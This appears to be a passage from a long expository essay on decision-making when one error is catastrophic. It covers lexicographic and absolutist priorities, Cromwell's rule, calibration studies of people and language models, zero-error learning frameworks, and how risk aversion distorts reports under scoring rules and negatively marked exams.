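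A lexicographic agent has no such threshold. It prefers silence to a gamble with any chance of success below 1, even 99.9999%, and switches only at 1. Smith notes that if an agent gives up continuity but satisfies the other standard axioms, a list of utilities compared in lexicographic order can represent its preferences, so the objection to such an agent isn't inconsistency. Smith doubts that everyone must satisfy continuity, since many people say that no small benefit justifies any risk of disaster. But the same people accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to the pharmacy.

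### When the agent must say yes or no

An alarm can't abstain, because a silent alarm means "no danger". If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the agent faces the same choice as the dam operator, and it should say "yes" whenever its credence p that the danger is real satisfies

p > 1/(1 + k)

As k grows, this threshold falls towards zero, and in the limit the agent says "yes" whenever it assigns the danger a probability above zero.

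Suppose an agent with calibrated credences screens 1,000 patients for a disease. It puts the chance of disease at 0.1% for 900 of them, 5% for 90 and 60% for the other 10, so about 11 of the 1,000 are ill.

| Cost of a miss, k | Threshold for "yes" | Patients told "yes" | Share of them who are ill | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 60% | 5.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 100 | 10.5% | 0.9 |
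| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1.1% | 0 |

In the last row, the agent misses nobody who is ill because it says "yes" to every patient, so a patient learns nothing from the answer. The 1.1% is the share of all 1,000 patients who are ill, which anyone could have quoted without examining them. The agent still knows which ten patients are in most danger, but a reader can't learn this from its reports. If the agent had reported inflated probabilities instead, a reader who knew k could have recovered its credences from them.

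A finite penalty is again enough. If the agent's lowest credence is 0.1%, it says "yes" to everyone at any k above 999. This mirrors the silencing bound and is even closer to Hájek's finite version of the wager, in which the reward has to be large enough for the most sceptical person.

Treating only one of the two errors as catastrophic therefore favours the answer that cannot lead to that error. A false alarm could also kill, for example if the warning triggers the evacuation of an intensive care ward. If both errors then score minus infinity, every option ties for the agent, as it did for the doctor.

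### Absolute prohibitions under risk

A closely related problem arises for moral absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked how such a prohibition applies when the agent isn't sure whether an act falls under it. In their example, a skier endangers several people, perhaps on purpose and perhaps not, and the only way to stop him is to kill him.

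In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three possible answers. The first is that an absolute prohibition covers any act with some chance of being the forbidden kind, which rules out almost everything. A court could never convict anyone, since the defendant might be innocent, just as an agent facing an infinite penalty could never answer. The second is that the prohibition covers only acts that are certain to be of the forbidden kind, but then it would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. The third sets a threshold, so the agent may take a risk below, say, 1% for a good enough reason, but never a larger one.

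Acceptable risks add up, which creates a problem for a threshold. Suppose each answer carries an independent 0.1% risk of a catastrophic error, below the 1% threshold. The chance of at least one such error exceeds 1% after eleven answers, and after 1,000 it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent may give all 1,000 answers if the threshold applies to each one, but not if it applies to the whole series, even though the conduct is the same. Huemer's relevant principle is that "two rights don't make a wrong", meaning that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other, then performing both is permissible too.

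A defender could insist that the limit applies to the series. Huemer replies by imagining a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, or one in 100,000 if the limit is 1%. A million convictions at close to that risk would put about ten innocent people in prison, so the system as a whole would almost certainly break the rule. Counting risks separately for each juror would, oddly, hold jurors to different standards. With a 5% limit, a juror who had once voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next trial, while another juror needed only 95%.

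The limit could instead apply to each potential victim, so that nobody faces more than, say, a 10% risk. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing its million innocent inhabitants. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city. This objection matters for any agent that answers many people, because a limit on each person's risk does not cap the total number of people the agent harms.

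Some absolutists prohibit only intended harm, arguing that people can know their own intentions even when they can't know the consequences. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt anyone is ever completely certain of their own intentions. He adds that an agent who means to harm a particular person must still ask how likely that person is to be innocent, so the absolutist still needs a threshold for that probability.

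The distinction is useful for reports, though. An agent that knows its own beliefs can obey a rule against lying and still answer freely, because the rule only requires it to believe what it asserts. But it can break a rule against error despite honesty and care, because whether an assertion is true depends on the world.

Huemer's own solution is to replace the infinite weight with a finite one. If certainly doing something forbidden has weight W against it, then a chance p of doing it has weight p × W. In a scoring rule, W corresponds to a finite penalty L.

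### What defenders of absolute priority can say

One defence is to ignore very small risks, but Martin Smith shows that whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on how the agent divides up the outcomes. In his example, a pile holds ten million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and the agent may ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million. If the agent hands someone a pill at random, the chance that it is poisoned is one in a million, which is too large to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so an agent that lists the pills separately can ignore each one. It could ignore every painkiller in the same way, which would leave no outcomes to evaluate.

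Smith's remedy is to decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains ten poisoned pills would not need one, however finely the agent divides the outcomes. On this view, an agent might ignore the chance that a carefully checked calculation is wrong, but not the chance that a particular lottery ticket will win, even if the win is less likely than the error.

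The best general reply is that the critics have attacked the wrong kind of absolutism. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that fixed limits on risk fail, and proves it. Under a fixed limit, whether the same conduct is allowed can depend on whether it is described as one series or as many acts. A fixed limit also gives poor guidance in emergencies. A 1% limit forbids a 2% risk and a 40% risk alike, even when the agent must take one of them.

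Lee-Stronach identifies two rules that compare the available options and avoid both faults. One is the lexicographic rule. The other caps the total value of good results, however many there are, below the disvalue of one serious wrong.

Lee-Stronach also explains why anyone would value things this way. Absolutists can hold that avoiding certain wrongs is a precondition for the good to count at all, so happiness produced by torturing a child has little or no moral value to set against the torture. They then don't need to treat the wrong as infinitely bad. Critics think they do because they assume that a benefit has the same worth whatever else the act involves, which would mean that enough benefits outweigh any finite wrong.

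This is a good answer to the charge that absolute priority is arbitrary, but the precondition is weaker than it looks when used as a scoring rule. Suppose an exam gives one mark per correct answer and cancels all the marks if any answer is catastrophically wrong. A candidate who has a 0.1% risk of such an error on each of 1,000 questions, and is otherwise always right, expects about 90 marks from answering 100 questions and 368 from answering all of them. She does best to answer everything, even though this gives her a 63% chance of a catastrophic error. The rule cancels the marks she earned but adds no penalty for the error. The lexicographic rule adds that penalty, but it also makes answering nothing the best choice for any agent that can abstain safely.

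The bounded version avoids this. Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach show in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that an absolutist can use orthodox expected utility theory. In Martin Smith's illustration, he counts the first headache as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, and a death as 2. No number of headaches is as bad as a certain death, but a one-in-ten-million risk of death is far less bad than one headache, so the friend may drive to the pharmacy.

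Smith objects that this gives people's wellbeing unequal weight, since the tenth headache counts for only 1/512 as much as the first. The same happens if useful answers diminish in value at this rate. If each answer carries a 0.1% risk of an error with a penalty of 2, an agent would answer nine questions and refuse the tenth, even if the tenth person needed an answer just as badly. A slower decline would let it answer more questions, but the total value of its answers must still level off. The absolutist can therefore accept small risks without contradiction, but must treat later benefits as worth less than earlier ones.

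### Believing truth and shunning error

Epistemologists ask a similar question about belief, where suspending judgment takes the place of silence. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James pointed out that believing truth and avoiding error are separate aims, since a person could avoid all error by believing nothing, but would then have no true beliefs either. He was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought Clifford was too afraid of being wrong, and compared him to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

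Easwaran (2016) gives these two aims numerical weights in *Dr. Truthlove*. The title character gains R for each true belief and loses W for each false one, so believing a statement is worthwhile when her credence in it is above W/(R + W). If R = 1 and W = L, this value is the break-even threshold t.

Dr. Truthlove has written a long book and believes every claim in it, but she knows that earlier books on the subject all contained mistakes. Suppose her book makes 500 independent claims, she is 99% sure of each, and W is 19 times R, so her threshold for believing a claim is 95%. She should believe all 500 claims. She should also believe that at least one of them is false, because the chance of that is 99.3%. These 501 beliefs can't all be true, so she is certain to be wrong about something. Her expected score is still about 401R, compared with 0 for believing nothing.

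An unlimited weight on error would require her to give up every claim in the book, as well as her well-founded belief that the book contains a mistake. Any finite W above about 151 times R would also rule out all 501 beliefs. She would then be safe from error, but nobody could learn anything from her about the subject of her book.

Richard Pettigrew studies attitudes to this kind of risk for credences instead of all-or-nothing beliefs. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he uses strictly proper scoring rules to measure how accurate credences are and asks how an agent should choose its credences before it has any evidence. He argues that agents may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the best and worst cases, so two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

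An agent that looks only at the worst case starts with equal credence in every possibility. For a yes/no question under the Brier rule, a 50% credence in yes loses 0.25 whichever answer is true, while a 70% credence loses 0.49 if the answer is no. In Pettigrew's account, worst-case reasoning sets only the agent's starting credences, and evidence can then move them anywhere. If the agent reasoned this way about every report, it would answer 50% whatever it had learned.

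## Can anything be said when no error is allowed?

An agent that faces an infinite penalty for error and can safely abstain answers only if it is certain, meaning its credence is exactly 1. Statisticians mostly advise against certainty, and people and language models that claim to be certain are often wrong. But learning theorists have shown that, under strong assumptions, a learner can answer many questions with no risk of error.

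### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign a credence of 0 or 1, except to logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

The main reason for the rule is that an agent can't learn from evidence about something it is already certain of. When an agent sees evidence E, Bayes' theorem multiplies its credence in a hypothesis H by P(E | H)/P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. A credence of 0 or 1 stays the same whatever the evidence. Lindley recommended leaving perhaps one chance in a million for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and you still wouldn't believe it. If the samples were a billion times more likely on a cheese moon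 than on a rocky one, a credence of one in a million would rise to about 99.9%.

An agent that follows the rule never reaches a credence of 1 in any claim about the world, so if the penalty for error is infinite, it will not say whether a dam will hold or a drug is safe.

The exception for logical truths seems to let the agent say something, but only if it can recognize a logical truth. *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* assigns a credence of 1 to "All bachelors are unmarried", which is true by definition. Other logical truths are harder to recognize. Logic alone settles whether 8,051 is prime, but someone who tries every divisor up to its square root and makes a mistake at 83 will conclude that it is, and so be certain of a logical falsehood, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. Standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which suits an ideal agent that never makes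 mistakes, but an agent with good reason to doubt its own arithmetic can't safely follow that requirement.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The same worry applies to scientific calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

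P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. For an agent deciding whether to announce that there is no danger, this lowers the largest tolerable penalty L from about a billion to just under a million. If the reported chance is zero, the first term is zero but the second is unchanged.

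Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument could, in general, lower the estimate just as well as raise it. But when the reported chance is one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher, so doubt raises it. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers a credence of 99.9999999%.

Another objection is that the problem seems hopeless because no argument can rule out a flaw in itself. They reply that a second, independent argument can reduce the risk. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. Independence is hard to achieve, though, when two teams use the same theory or data.

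### What a computer-checked proof removes

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that about 1–2% of doses are wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations isn't an unreasonable estimate. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

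A computer-checked proof guards against errors in the calculations. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows, so nobody has to trust the author's reasoning. The result could still be wrong if the formal statement doesn't express the intended claim, the axioms are faulty, or the checking software or hardware has a bug. Software bugs can last a long time, and one that appeared only on very large lists stayed in a standard search routine in Java's libraries for nine years.

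The check also covers only what someone has formalized. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) used Lean to check the finite case of one part of a theorem and two inequalities behind another part. The rest relies on an ordinary written proof.

For claims about the world, much of the doubt usually comes from the theory and the model. Suppose the chance of failure is one in 10,000 for the theory and one in 1,000 each for the model and the calculations. The argument then has a 0.21% chance of being flawed, and a perfect check of the calculations lowers this only to 0.11%. Even with a verified proof that the stress on a dam stays within a limit, for example, the measurements of the concrete could be wrong.

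### How often people are right when they are sure

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked participants to choose between two possible answers to a question, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and then give the odds that their choice was right. Across the experiments, answers given odds of 1,000 to 1, a credence of 99.9%, were right only 81–88% of the time. Answers given odds of a million to one were right 90–96% of the time.

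Many participants trusted their odds enough to accept a bet on them. If odds of a million to one had been right, answering would have gained points on average at any L below a million. But even at 96% accuracy, it would have lost points on average at any L above 24. Fischhoff and colleagues suggested that people partly reconstruct what they "remember" by inference, without noticing, and then treat the result as a fact they have looked up.

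### How often models are right when they are sure

Language models show a similar pattern. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. They stated 34.2% on average for a one-year margin, when the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a twenty-year margin, when it was 92.0%.

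So no single correction, such as subtracting nine points from every stated confidence, would fix the problem. The stated confidences were also coarse. Chat models that did not reason at length gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. A scale whose last steps are 95% and 100% cannot distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance of error from a one-in-a-million chance, and the right choice under a heavy penalty depends on that difference.

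More recent models vary widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models searched a folder of financial documents for answers. In its highest confidence band, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. That estimate is rough because there were only 41 questions and the grading method influenced several of the study's conclusions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small language model that runs on users' own devices. The model stated about 99% confidence on average, yet 67.9% of its factual answers were confident and wrong. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

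*EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about changes in land use, which they answered from satellite records. Some of them were far more selective about high confidence:

| Model | Share of runs with stated confidence of at least 90% | Accuracy in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 9.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% |
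| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% |

If either Claude model answered only at 90% or above, it would make no mistakes here but would leave more than 95% of the questions unanswered. A perfect record over so few runs is also weak evidence that the error rate is close to zero. GPT-6.1 Terra comes closest to combining high accuracy with useful coverage, but one error in 200 is too many when the penalty is 999.

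Brom and Weigang studied typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Jev, the commercial model in their study, gave 728 answers with a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them (99.45%) were right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a printed 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards, and four errors in 728 are about what one would expect at 0.995. The printed probability may therefore be accurate to two decimals, but a user who reads it as certainty will be wrong about once in 180 answers. Giving all 728 answers would have scored better than giving none only if the penalty for an error was below 181. Brom and Weigang also found that a single typo in the input could overturn a decision that had been assigned a probability of 0.9999.

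### Easy questions, every time

If certainty is justified anywhere, it should be on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants, running each prompt several times on each of 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

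The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, and they could produce a right answer in every family when given several tries. But when a model had to be right on every try at every variant, the five passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Rojas (2026), *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

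Kelly and colleagues included a seed prompt in the exam only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The result still undermines the argument that an agent can be certain because it has answered this kind of question correctly before. A model can succeed on one variant and fail on the next, and people can't easily predict which variants it will fail. Yet in the same month, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced with an AI model. Lean checked every line of that proof, but there is no comparable way to check a count of mugs.

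### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Learning theorists instead ask what a learner can safely conclude if the truth belongs to a known set of hypotheses. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, wanted a learner that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", is never wrong when it says yes or no, and rarely says "I don't know". They demanded zero error because a teacher taught their learner a complicated concept one sub-concept at a time, and a mistake in an early lesson could have corrupted everything built on it.

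The learner tracks the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every example so far. If all of these hypotheses give the same answer to a new question, the learner gives that answer. If any two disagree, it outputs "I don't know". Since the true hypothesis is always in the version space, a unanimous answer must be right.

For example, suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown cutoff between 0 and 100 mg and dangerous above it. The learner has seen that 12, 30 and 41 mg are safe and that 58 and 75 mg are dangerous. Any cutoff from 41 up to 58 fits these examples. Under all of them, 35 mg is safe and 60 mg is dangerous, so the learner can classify both doses. But 50 mg is safe under some and dangerous under others, so the learner abstains. If new doses are spread evenly from 0 to 100 mg, its coverage is 83% and its selective risk is zero.

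More examples increase coverage, while the risk stays at zero. With n examples at random doses and a cutoff well away from either end, the undecided gap averages about 2/(n + 1) of the range, or 2% after 99 examples and 0.2% after 999.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in their paper on the risk-coverage trade-off, call this rule perfect selective classification. They proved that it has the highest coverage of any rule with guaranteed zero error. A rule that answered more often would risk a mistake. For instance, the examples fit cutoffs of both 45 mg and 55 mg, so calling 50 mg either safe or dangerous could be wrong. The guarantee doesn't depend on which questions come up. If every later question concerns a dose between 41 and 58 mg, the learner may say nothing useful, but it won't make a mistake.

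### Questions in the worst order

Random examples shrink the gap quickly, but real questions may arrive in an awkward order. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework, KWIK, that allows for this. The learner faces questions in any order, must never give an inaccurate answer, and is shown the correct answer whenever it says "I don't know". The aim is to limit how often it says so.

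In one of the paper's examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is also present. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two people are. Memorizing the result for each possible group could take 2ⁿ observations, or 1,024 for ten customers. But there are only n(n − 1) possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, or 90 for ten customers. The owner says "I don't know" only when the pairs that fit all the results so far imply different outcomes, so seeing what happens rules out at least one pair. With ten customers, the owner therefore says it at most 89 times, and every prediction is right.

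Suppose the drug's cutoff has 100 possible values and the questions approach it one step at a time from the wrong end. The learner may still have to say "I don't know" 99 times, because each such answer may eliminate only one value.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how many abstentions a learner could avoid if it were allowed a few mistakes. With one mistake allowed, a simple strategy is to compare the number of surviving cutoffs on each side of each question. If fewer than ten are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates at least ten cutoffs, so this can happen at most nine times. If a majority answer is wrong, at most nine cutoffs survive. The learner then answers only when they all agree, and abstains at most eight more times. In total,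 it says "I don't know" at most 17 times instead of 99. In general, allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of abstentions from about the number of hypotheses to about its square root.

A learner that always follows the majority never abstains and makes at most six mistakes, since each mistake at least halves the number of surviving cutoffs. Over 1,000 questions, the zero-mistake learner is guaranteed at least 901 points. The one-mistake learner is guaranteed at least 982 − L, which is a better guarantee when L is below 81. Allowing one mistake can therefore be worthwhile even when the penalty is fairly heavy, but under an infinite penalty the learner must avoid all mistakes and, in the worst case, abstain 99 times.

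### When the assumptions fail

All of these guarantees require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses, and the zero-error rule also requires every example to be correct. If the real cutoff were 50 mg, a single false label marking the safe 41 mg dose as dangerous would lead the learner to conclude that the cutoff lies between 30 and 41 mg and to wrongly call 45 mg dangerous. All the remaining hypotheses would agree, so the learner would have no sign of the mistake.

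The learner can protect itself if it knows how many labels might be wrong, but only by saying less:

| Labels that may be wrong | Cutoffs still possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 to 58 mg | 83% |
| 1 | 30 to 75 mg | 55% |
| 2 | 12 to 100 mg | 12% |
| 3 | 0 to 100 mg | 0% |

If each label has some chance of being wrong, however small, no finite set of examples can rule out any cutoff with certainty, so the learner must abstain on every dose.

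Patients may also differ, so that 50 mg harms some and not others. Brom and Weigang prove a limit that applies in such cases. If the available information never makes any answer more than 98% likely, no method of choosing when to answer can be more than 98% accurate, however often it abstains. Only more information about the patient, or a less specific question, can raise the limit.

The KWIK framework handles this kind of noise by changing what the learner must predict. The learner estimates the probability that a coin will land heads, to within some tolerance, instead of predicting the toss itself, and accepts a small chance δ that the estimate is outside that tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that 265 tosses are enough for δ = 1% and 726 for δ = one in a million, but no finite number of tosses guarantees δ = 0.

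The truth may also lie outside the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the drug is dangerous above 50 mg but also, unexpectedly, between 20 and 25 mg. The five examples still fit a single cutoff, so the learner calls 22 mg safe and is wrong. If it instead allowed for every possible pattern of safe and dangerous doses, any dose it hadn't seen could be either safe or dangerous, so it could only repeat its five examples.

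A much smaller set of hypotheses can have the same effect. Suppose all cases lie on a circle, a straight line separates safe from dangerous cases, and every example so far is safe. For any new point on the circle, some line puts that point on the dangerous side and all the examples on the safe side. So the learner can never rule out danger at a new point, even after a million examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for straight-line boundaries, some distributions of cases reduce the guaranteed coverage to zero.

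Ord and colleagues' formula applies here too. The learner's chance of error if its assumptions hold, P(X | A), is zero, but its chance of error if they fail, P(X | not A), may not be. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its assumptions can give every unanimous answer at L = 99, because its credence in each answer is at least 99.9%. Under an infinite penalty, it must withhold an answer if the remaining 0.1% includes any chance that the answer is wrong.

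## How do people respond when one error costs far more than another?

An ideal agent maximizes its expected score. People care about what the score brings them, such as money, a university place or a good reputation, and the value of these rarely changes in proportion to the score. A proper scoring rule can therefore still give a person good reason to misreport.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists describe her with a utility function u that flattens as her payoff grows, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. They write u′ for the utility that one more dollar adds.

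Suppose an experimenter pays her 1 − (r − y)², in hundreds of dollars, for reporting r. This is the Brier rule with 1 added so that she never loses money. Her best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [u′(pay if the event happens) / u′(pay if it doesn't)] × p/(1 − p)

The director's rule, which multiplied the loss from missed floods, gave the same equation with k in place of the bracket. If the forecaster reports more than one half, she earns more when the event happens, so an extra dollar is worth less to her in that case. The bracket is then below 1, and her report is below her credence. When her credence is below one half, her report is above it for the same reason. With a square-root utility function, she reports a credence of 80% as about 74% and a credence of 99% as about 96%. In the second case, a reader who takes her report at face value would think an error more than three times as likely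 as she does.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this shift towards one half occurs under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and that it grows with risk aversion. For the logarithmic rule they give a formula. If the experimenter multiplies the score by b, and the agent has a constant aversion α to gambles of a given size, then

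reported odds = (true odds)^(1/(1 + αb))

At αb = 0.1, an agent with a credence of 99% reports 98.5%. If the experimenter makes the stakes ten times as large, she reports 90.9%, and at αb = 9 she reports only 61.3%. Raising the stakes to make her take the question seriously therefore makes her report less informative. (This depends on the kind of risk aversion. If her attitude depends only on the share of her wealth at stake, multiplying the payments changes nothing.)

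With more than two outcomes, the reported probabilities move closer together. In one example, an agent has credences of 30%, 5% and 65%. Her best report for the first outcome is about 35%, which is above one third even though her credence is below it. Her best report for the second is about 14%, so if that outcome is the catastrophe, she reports nearly three times her credence in it.

Risk aversion matters even more when the agent can only answer or abstain. Take a student with constant risk aversion who would accept a coin toss to win 10 points only if she stood to lose less than 4.9. She needs more confidence than the break-even threshold before she answers:

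| Error penalty L | Threshold for maximizing expected score | This student's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 93.9% |
| 49 | 98% | 99.93% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.9995% |

Her risk aversion hardly matters with the small penalties that exams use. But when the penalty is L = 99, she answers only if her chance of error is below about one in 209,000, while the designer wants her to answer whenever it is below one in 100.

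### Penalties that nobody can collect

Limited liability has the opposite effect. If a student can lose at most 9 points, a stated penalty of 99 or 999 is really a penalty of 9, and she should answer whenever she is more than 90% sure. Once she has lost the 9 points, further errors can't lower her score, so she may as well guess. An experimenter who pays $1 for a correct answer and wants a real penalty of $99 must first give each participant $99 to lose, and more if there are several questions.

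Pass marks create a similar problem. An applicant who is one point short of admission with one question left will be rejected if she leaves it blank, so she should answer if she thinks she has any chance of being right, however large the penalty. An applicant who is already above the pass mark, but would fall below it with one wrong answer, should leave the question blank even if she is 99% sure.

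A designer who announces a huge penalty can't easily predict its effect, because risk aversion makes people more reluctant to answer than the designer intends, while limited liability makes them more willing.

### Paying with chances of a prize

Economists have tried to remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a prize instead of money. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a rule that gives the agent a fixed prize if her loss is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. With the Brier loss and a random number between 0 and 1, her chance of winning the larger prize is 1 − (r − y)². Because only two payoffs are possible, she wants the best chance of the larger prize whatever her attitude to risk, and she gets it by reporting her credence.

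When scores determine the chance of winning the larger prize, the worst result is missing that prize, so participants never owe the experimenter money. But a chance of winning can't fall below zero, which rules out the unlimited penalty of the logarithmic rule. A large finite penalty is possible only if the other differences in payoff shrink. To reproduce L = 99, where a wrong answer loses 99 times what a correct one gains relative to abstaining, a correct answer must always win, a wrong one must never win, and abstaining must win 99% of the time. With an $8 prize, a correct answer is then worth only 8 cents more on average than saying "I don't know".

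Early evidence favoured the lottery rule over the ordinary quadratic one, and a near replication by Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, in *Replication*, supported Hossain and Okui's results. But a rule can do better than the quadratic one without getting people to report honestly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do so with a task in which an honest report required no calculation. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked for the chance that the urn was red. They also told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8. About 60 students also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report, and another 60 did not.

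| Probability given to students | False reports with the chances shown | False reports without them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| All | 41.5% | 21.7% |

A false report here is any number other than the one the student had just read. Most of the extra false reports fell between the true probability and 50%. A third group started without the details but learned its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

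The reason may be that a less extreme report gives up little overall and protects much better against the unlikely outcome. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 80% wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. If she reports 70%, these chances become 91% and 51%, or 83% overall, so she gives up one percentage point, worth 8 cents. The temptation is stronger near certainty. Reporting 89% when the truth is 99% also lowers the overall chance of winning by one point, but raises the chance in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%.

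Danz and colleagues found no link between false reports and the students' measured risk aversion, which the lottery should have made irrelevant. Some students had trouble combining the two chances, since a calculator that combined them cut false reports to 32.5%. Others seem to have wanted the protection. When a separate group of 162 chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs, most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

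This distortion can change a study's conclusions. In a replication of an experiment on gender and competition, when participants didn't see the incentives, men put their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. When participants saw the incentives, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

One practical response is to tell people truthfully that accuracy pays and describe the procedure without a table of chances. With this approach, 24.5% of reports were false, but it works by keeping people from thinking about the incentives, which is an odd way to use them. Repeating a known probability is also easier than forming a belief, so the experiment doesn't show whether incentives encourage people to think harder. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, on 190researchblog, summarizes an online comparison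 by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon with a similar result. Complex incentives did not always produce better data than simply asking.

### Blank answers in exams

Exams with negative marking provide much more evidence, and their results matter to the people taking them, but the penalties are small. With five options and a quarter-point penalty, the break-even threshold is 20%, which is the chance that a random guess is right. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and expects to gain 0.0625 points by guessing. Leaving a question blank is therefore usually a mistake for a student who knows something about it and wants the highest expected mark.

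*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants answered practice questions from an American history test, some with a penalty for wrong answers and some without. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in risk preferences explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

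Pekkarinen (*Gender differences in behaviour under competitive pressure*, 2015) studied entrance exams for economics and business degrees at Finnish universities. He estimated each applicant's chance of answering each question correctly, then calculated the number of blanks that would have maximised their chance of admission. This calculation accounts for the pass-mark problem, since the best number depended on the university and the applicant's points from school. Women missed the best number by more than men did because they left too many questions blank, and they were less likely to gain a place.

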